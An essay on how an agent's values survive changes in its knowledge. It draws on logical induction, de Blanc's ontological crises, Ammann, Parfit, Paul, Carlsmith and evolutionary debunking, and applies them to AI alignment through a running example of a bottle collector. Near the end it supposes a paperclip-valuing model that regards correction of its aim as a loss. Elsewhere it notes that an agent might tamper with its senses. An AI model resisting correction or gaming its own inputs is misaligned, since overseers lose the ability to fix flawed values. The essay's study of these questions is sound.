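A logical inductor trusts its later self. Roughly, if it learns that it will be more than 80% confident of something, it becomes at least about 80% confident now. The exact theorem is more complicated because of sentences like "My later confidence in this sentence will be below 80%." If the inductor learned that its later confidence would be above 80%, it would know the sentence was false. In the theorem, the inductor's information about its later beliefs is therefore slightly blurred.

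*Logical Induction* (2016), the full account of the framework, also proves that if T is consistent, the reasoner becomes almost certain that no proof below a given length derives a contradiction from T, even if that length grows as fast as any computable function. But its confidence that T has no contradictions at all never approaches certainty.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their logical inductor uses its resources inefficiently and does not make decisions. They also say that these results hold only in the long run, with poor guarantees about how long that is. This limits their use to the Curator, who needs to know whether to hand over the bottles this week.

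Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove that certain agents who maximise expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents follow "updateless" decision theory, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. The proof assumes that nobody rewards or punishes them for how they think. The most realistic version of the proof also assumes that an agent can estimate how good its best choice will be as accurately as if it knew what the choice was. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Even if researchers can weaken these assumptions, an agent can trust itself to pursue its aim without knowing whether the aim is worth pursuing.

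### When an aim loses its object

An agent can reason perfectly and still find that its goal no longer makes sense. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines a machine that has learned classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. This is an ontological crisis, because the machine's goal refers to things that its new picture of the world doesn't contain.

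De Blanc proposes working out how the agent's new model of the world corresponds to its old one, then carrying the old values across. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at either end, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc wrote a program to look for a way of translating between the two models, so that each would predict as well as possible what the other says will happen when the agent moves, and what it will see. The best translation it found, with the numbers rounded, was:

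| Probability that the new square corresponds to | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find the value of a new square, the agent multiplies the value of each old square by the probability in the table and adds the results. If φ(*i*, *s*) is the probability that new square *s* corresponds to old square *i*, then

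*U*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> φ(*i*, *s*) × *U*<sub>old</sub>(*i*)

The agent gave old square 4 a value of 1 and the others 0, so the new values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

But if the agent had wanted to stand on the third square, the same table would give new values of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, so it would now prefer the fourth square. That translation is right if the agent wanted to be one step from the right end, but not if it wanted to be two steps from the left. In the old corridor these were the same place, so the agent never needed to decide between them. The program compares only the layout of the corridors and what the agent would see, so it cannot determine why the agent wanted that square.

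De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. He also considers defining an agent's goal by what it senses, since its senses stay the same when its theories change. He rejects this because programmers usually care about the world, and an agent with such a goal may tamper with its senses. For example, if the collector only wanted to see shelves full of bottles, a convincing photograph would satisfy that goal.

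People's values seem to survive most changes in their understanding of physics. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because human values concern things like tables and chairs, not the particles that compose them. The collector can learn quantum mechanics without wondering whether she still wants bottles. But Demski and Garrabrant also want to know what happens to values when the higher-level concepts change. Suppose she collects the work of a single eighteenth-century glassmaker, and historians discover that his name was a trademark shared by forty workshops. She could go on collecting everything with the mark, choose the best workshop, or give up. She can't decide by consulting her old aim, because she formed it when she thought the glassmaker was one man.

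De Blanc's method also needs a utility function to translate, and people may not have one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that organisms tell good from bad using mechanisms that evolved at different times, respond to different situations and are mostly implicit, so no single function can replace them. If so, the collector can't write down her values and check the translation line by line.

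### Values for situations nobody foresaw

Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that any agent with limited powers of thought will sometimes face a situation that its existing values don't cover, because it can't start life with a complete list of the situations it might face. It must then form a new value. Ammann also counts refining a value as a change in values. Her example is Clara, who thinks that honesty means not saying false things, and later decides that it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

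Someone might object that Clara held the fuller value all along and only discovered it. Ammann replies that she could have refined it in other ways, for instance by deciding that white lies are acceptable. If nothing in her earlier values settled which way she would go, she wasn't just discovering what they were. A harder objection is that people's deepest aims stay fixed and only their views about how to achieve them change. Garry learns to love poetry, but perhaps he wanted pleasure throughout and has found another source of it. Ammann's argument shows that agents have to evaluate new things, but not that their final aims must change, since Garry could evaluate new things by how much pleasure they give him. But an aim general enough to cover every future situation may be too vague to settle what to do in many of them.

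Some aims are meant to handle situations no one foresaw. *Ah Motiva 2* gives the example of people who value parliamentary government. They want a parliament to decide whatever comes up, rather than any particular law or budget. This kind of value can handle a lot of novelty, but if a powerful new technology appears and the parliament can't understand it, people who do may take over. *Ah Motiva 2* concludes that such a value will last only if it can keep up with new ways of thinking as well as new problems. Even then, someone has to decide whether the parliament that has kept up is still the one people valued.

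### What would she want if she knew more?

The collector might hope to settle these questions by asking what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through. This is Parfit's Deliberative version of the theory that people have most reason to pursue their present aims. It seems to let her correct her values without accepting anyone else's, and it works well in simple cases. If half of her bottles are modern fakes, she would stop wanting those once she found out, however she found out.

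Other facts are harder for an agent to learn without changing. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses "transformative experiences", such as becoming a parent, which change people's values in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. One of her examples is the chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has done it recommends it, but they now judge it as vampires, and a human can't know what it is like without becoming one. A childless woman who wants to know whether she would value being a parent has a similar problem. She doesn't know what it is like before she has a child, and by the time she does, having the child has changed the values she would use to judge it.

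The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people can approach such changes rationally. According to Ammann's summary, Callard describes people who aspire to value something before they fully grasp what is good about it, as someone might work at appreciating fine cooking. This explains why a person would begin. But being glad to have succeeded can't show that the person was right to try, since someone who learned to enjoy humiliating people might be glad too.

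The order in which someone learns things may also affect what they value, even if they end up knowing the same facts. Ammann imagines a child who hates violence and who, depending on his experiences, might become a pacifist or come to think that a strong state is needed to keep violence down. If the collector reads about the history of glassmaking for a year and then volunteers in a hospital, she may see the bottles as something precious that she must balance against the patients' needs. If she volunteers first, the history books may seem a distraction.

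She could try to remove the effect of order by keeping only the aims she would have whatever order she learned the facts in, but this may leave her with hardly any aims. She could average the aims that different orders produce, but then she has to decide how much each order counts. She could give priority to experiences that people find moving, or distrust them for that reason. She can't choose among these procedures without relying on some view about which influences improve a person's judgment.

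In his essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, Carlsmith raises a problem for people who want to defer to an idealized version of themselves. They have many versions to choose from, which may disagree, and nothing seems to make one of them the authority. They can't solve this by asking which procedure their idealized self would choose, because they would first need to know which idealized self to ask. He thinks that at some point people have to decide what to care about, because no fact about their idealized selves determines the answer, though he doesn't conclude that reflection is useless.

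The choice of procedure matters most when the critic hopes to reform somebody. Suppose Caligula has read everything there is to know about pain and still wants to cause it. The critic may reply that he won't be fully informed until he has felt what his victims feel. That might well change him, but it might also just frighten him. He can ask why an experience that would weaken his resolve should count as information when enjoying torture doesn't count as information for the critic. The critic will probably answer that sympathy helps people see what matters, which Caligula denies.

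### What can an outsider see?

An outside observer may know where an agent's values came from even if the agent doesn't. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain why this could matter with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it.

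Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. In 2006, Sharon Street, who also defended the coherence of indifference to future Tuesdays, gave one of the best known. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value, and there is no reason to think that knowing the truth about value would have helped anyone have more children. People who believe in such truths therefore face a dilemma. If selection had nothing to do with these truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for it to have led people to them. If they say that selection favored people who saw the truth, they give a poor scientific explanation, because there is a simpler one: parents who cared about their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not children are worth caring about.

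This argument threatens values only if there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street concludes that there are no such truths, not that parents should stop caring about their children. The collector can likewise reply that if her reasons for wanting bottles come from what she values, the history of her values can't show that they missed a truth independent of anyone's attitudes.

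Other debunking arguments attack only some values. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. They also cite François Jaquet, who uses a similar argument against favoring our own species. These arguments are more useful to a critic because she can replace the values they undermine with the ones they don't. But she has to show that the values she keeps have a better origin, and an egoist will want to examine the origin of impartial concern.

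Dale and Saad apply these arguments to the problem of giving AI systems suitable values. Many technical proposals assume that a system should do what people want, or what they would want if they were better informed. But some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record gives little reason to expect good results from following human preferences. The conclusion of an ambitious debunking argument, that all human values are deeply and irremediably mistaken, would make matters worse. Engineers then couldn't solve the problem by telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because the judgment that it should do so would be as suspect as any other. The baobab example doesn't support calling all human values mistaken, however, because the pill removes the reason for a belief without making the belief false.

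Dale and Saad add that a debunking argument doesn't need to be sound to matter. An engineer with misleading evidence for such an argument shouldn't simply build her values into a machine. A machine that found one convincing might also change its values, whatever its designers intended. Dale and Saad favor a "parliamentary" approach, meant for cases where nobody is sure which moral view is right.

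An AI company can know much more about how its model acquired its values than anyone knows about how human values evolved. But Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude says that imperfect training could give a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the model being aware of it, so people need enough oversight to notice and correct such errors. This argument can hold even if the overseers' own values are imperfect, as long as they can sometimes catch a mistake that the model can't and don't introduce worse ones by correcting it.

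A model with good values could accept this reasoning, because it can't tell by introspection whether its values are good or only seem good to it. But a model that cared only about paperclips, and knew it, would not have this reason to welcome correction. It would regard a change to its aim as a loss, no matter how well its overseers understood where the aim came from.

The collector's brother can help her in a similar way. He can count the bottles she broke and forgot about, and notice that she started collecting the month after her father died. She may decide that she wanted her father's company, and lose interest in bottles. Or she may say that she learned to love them through grief. Her brother can tell her how her love of bottles began, but to call it a mistake he has to rely on his own values, which also have a history.
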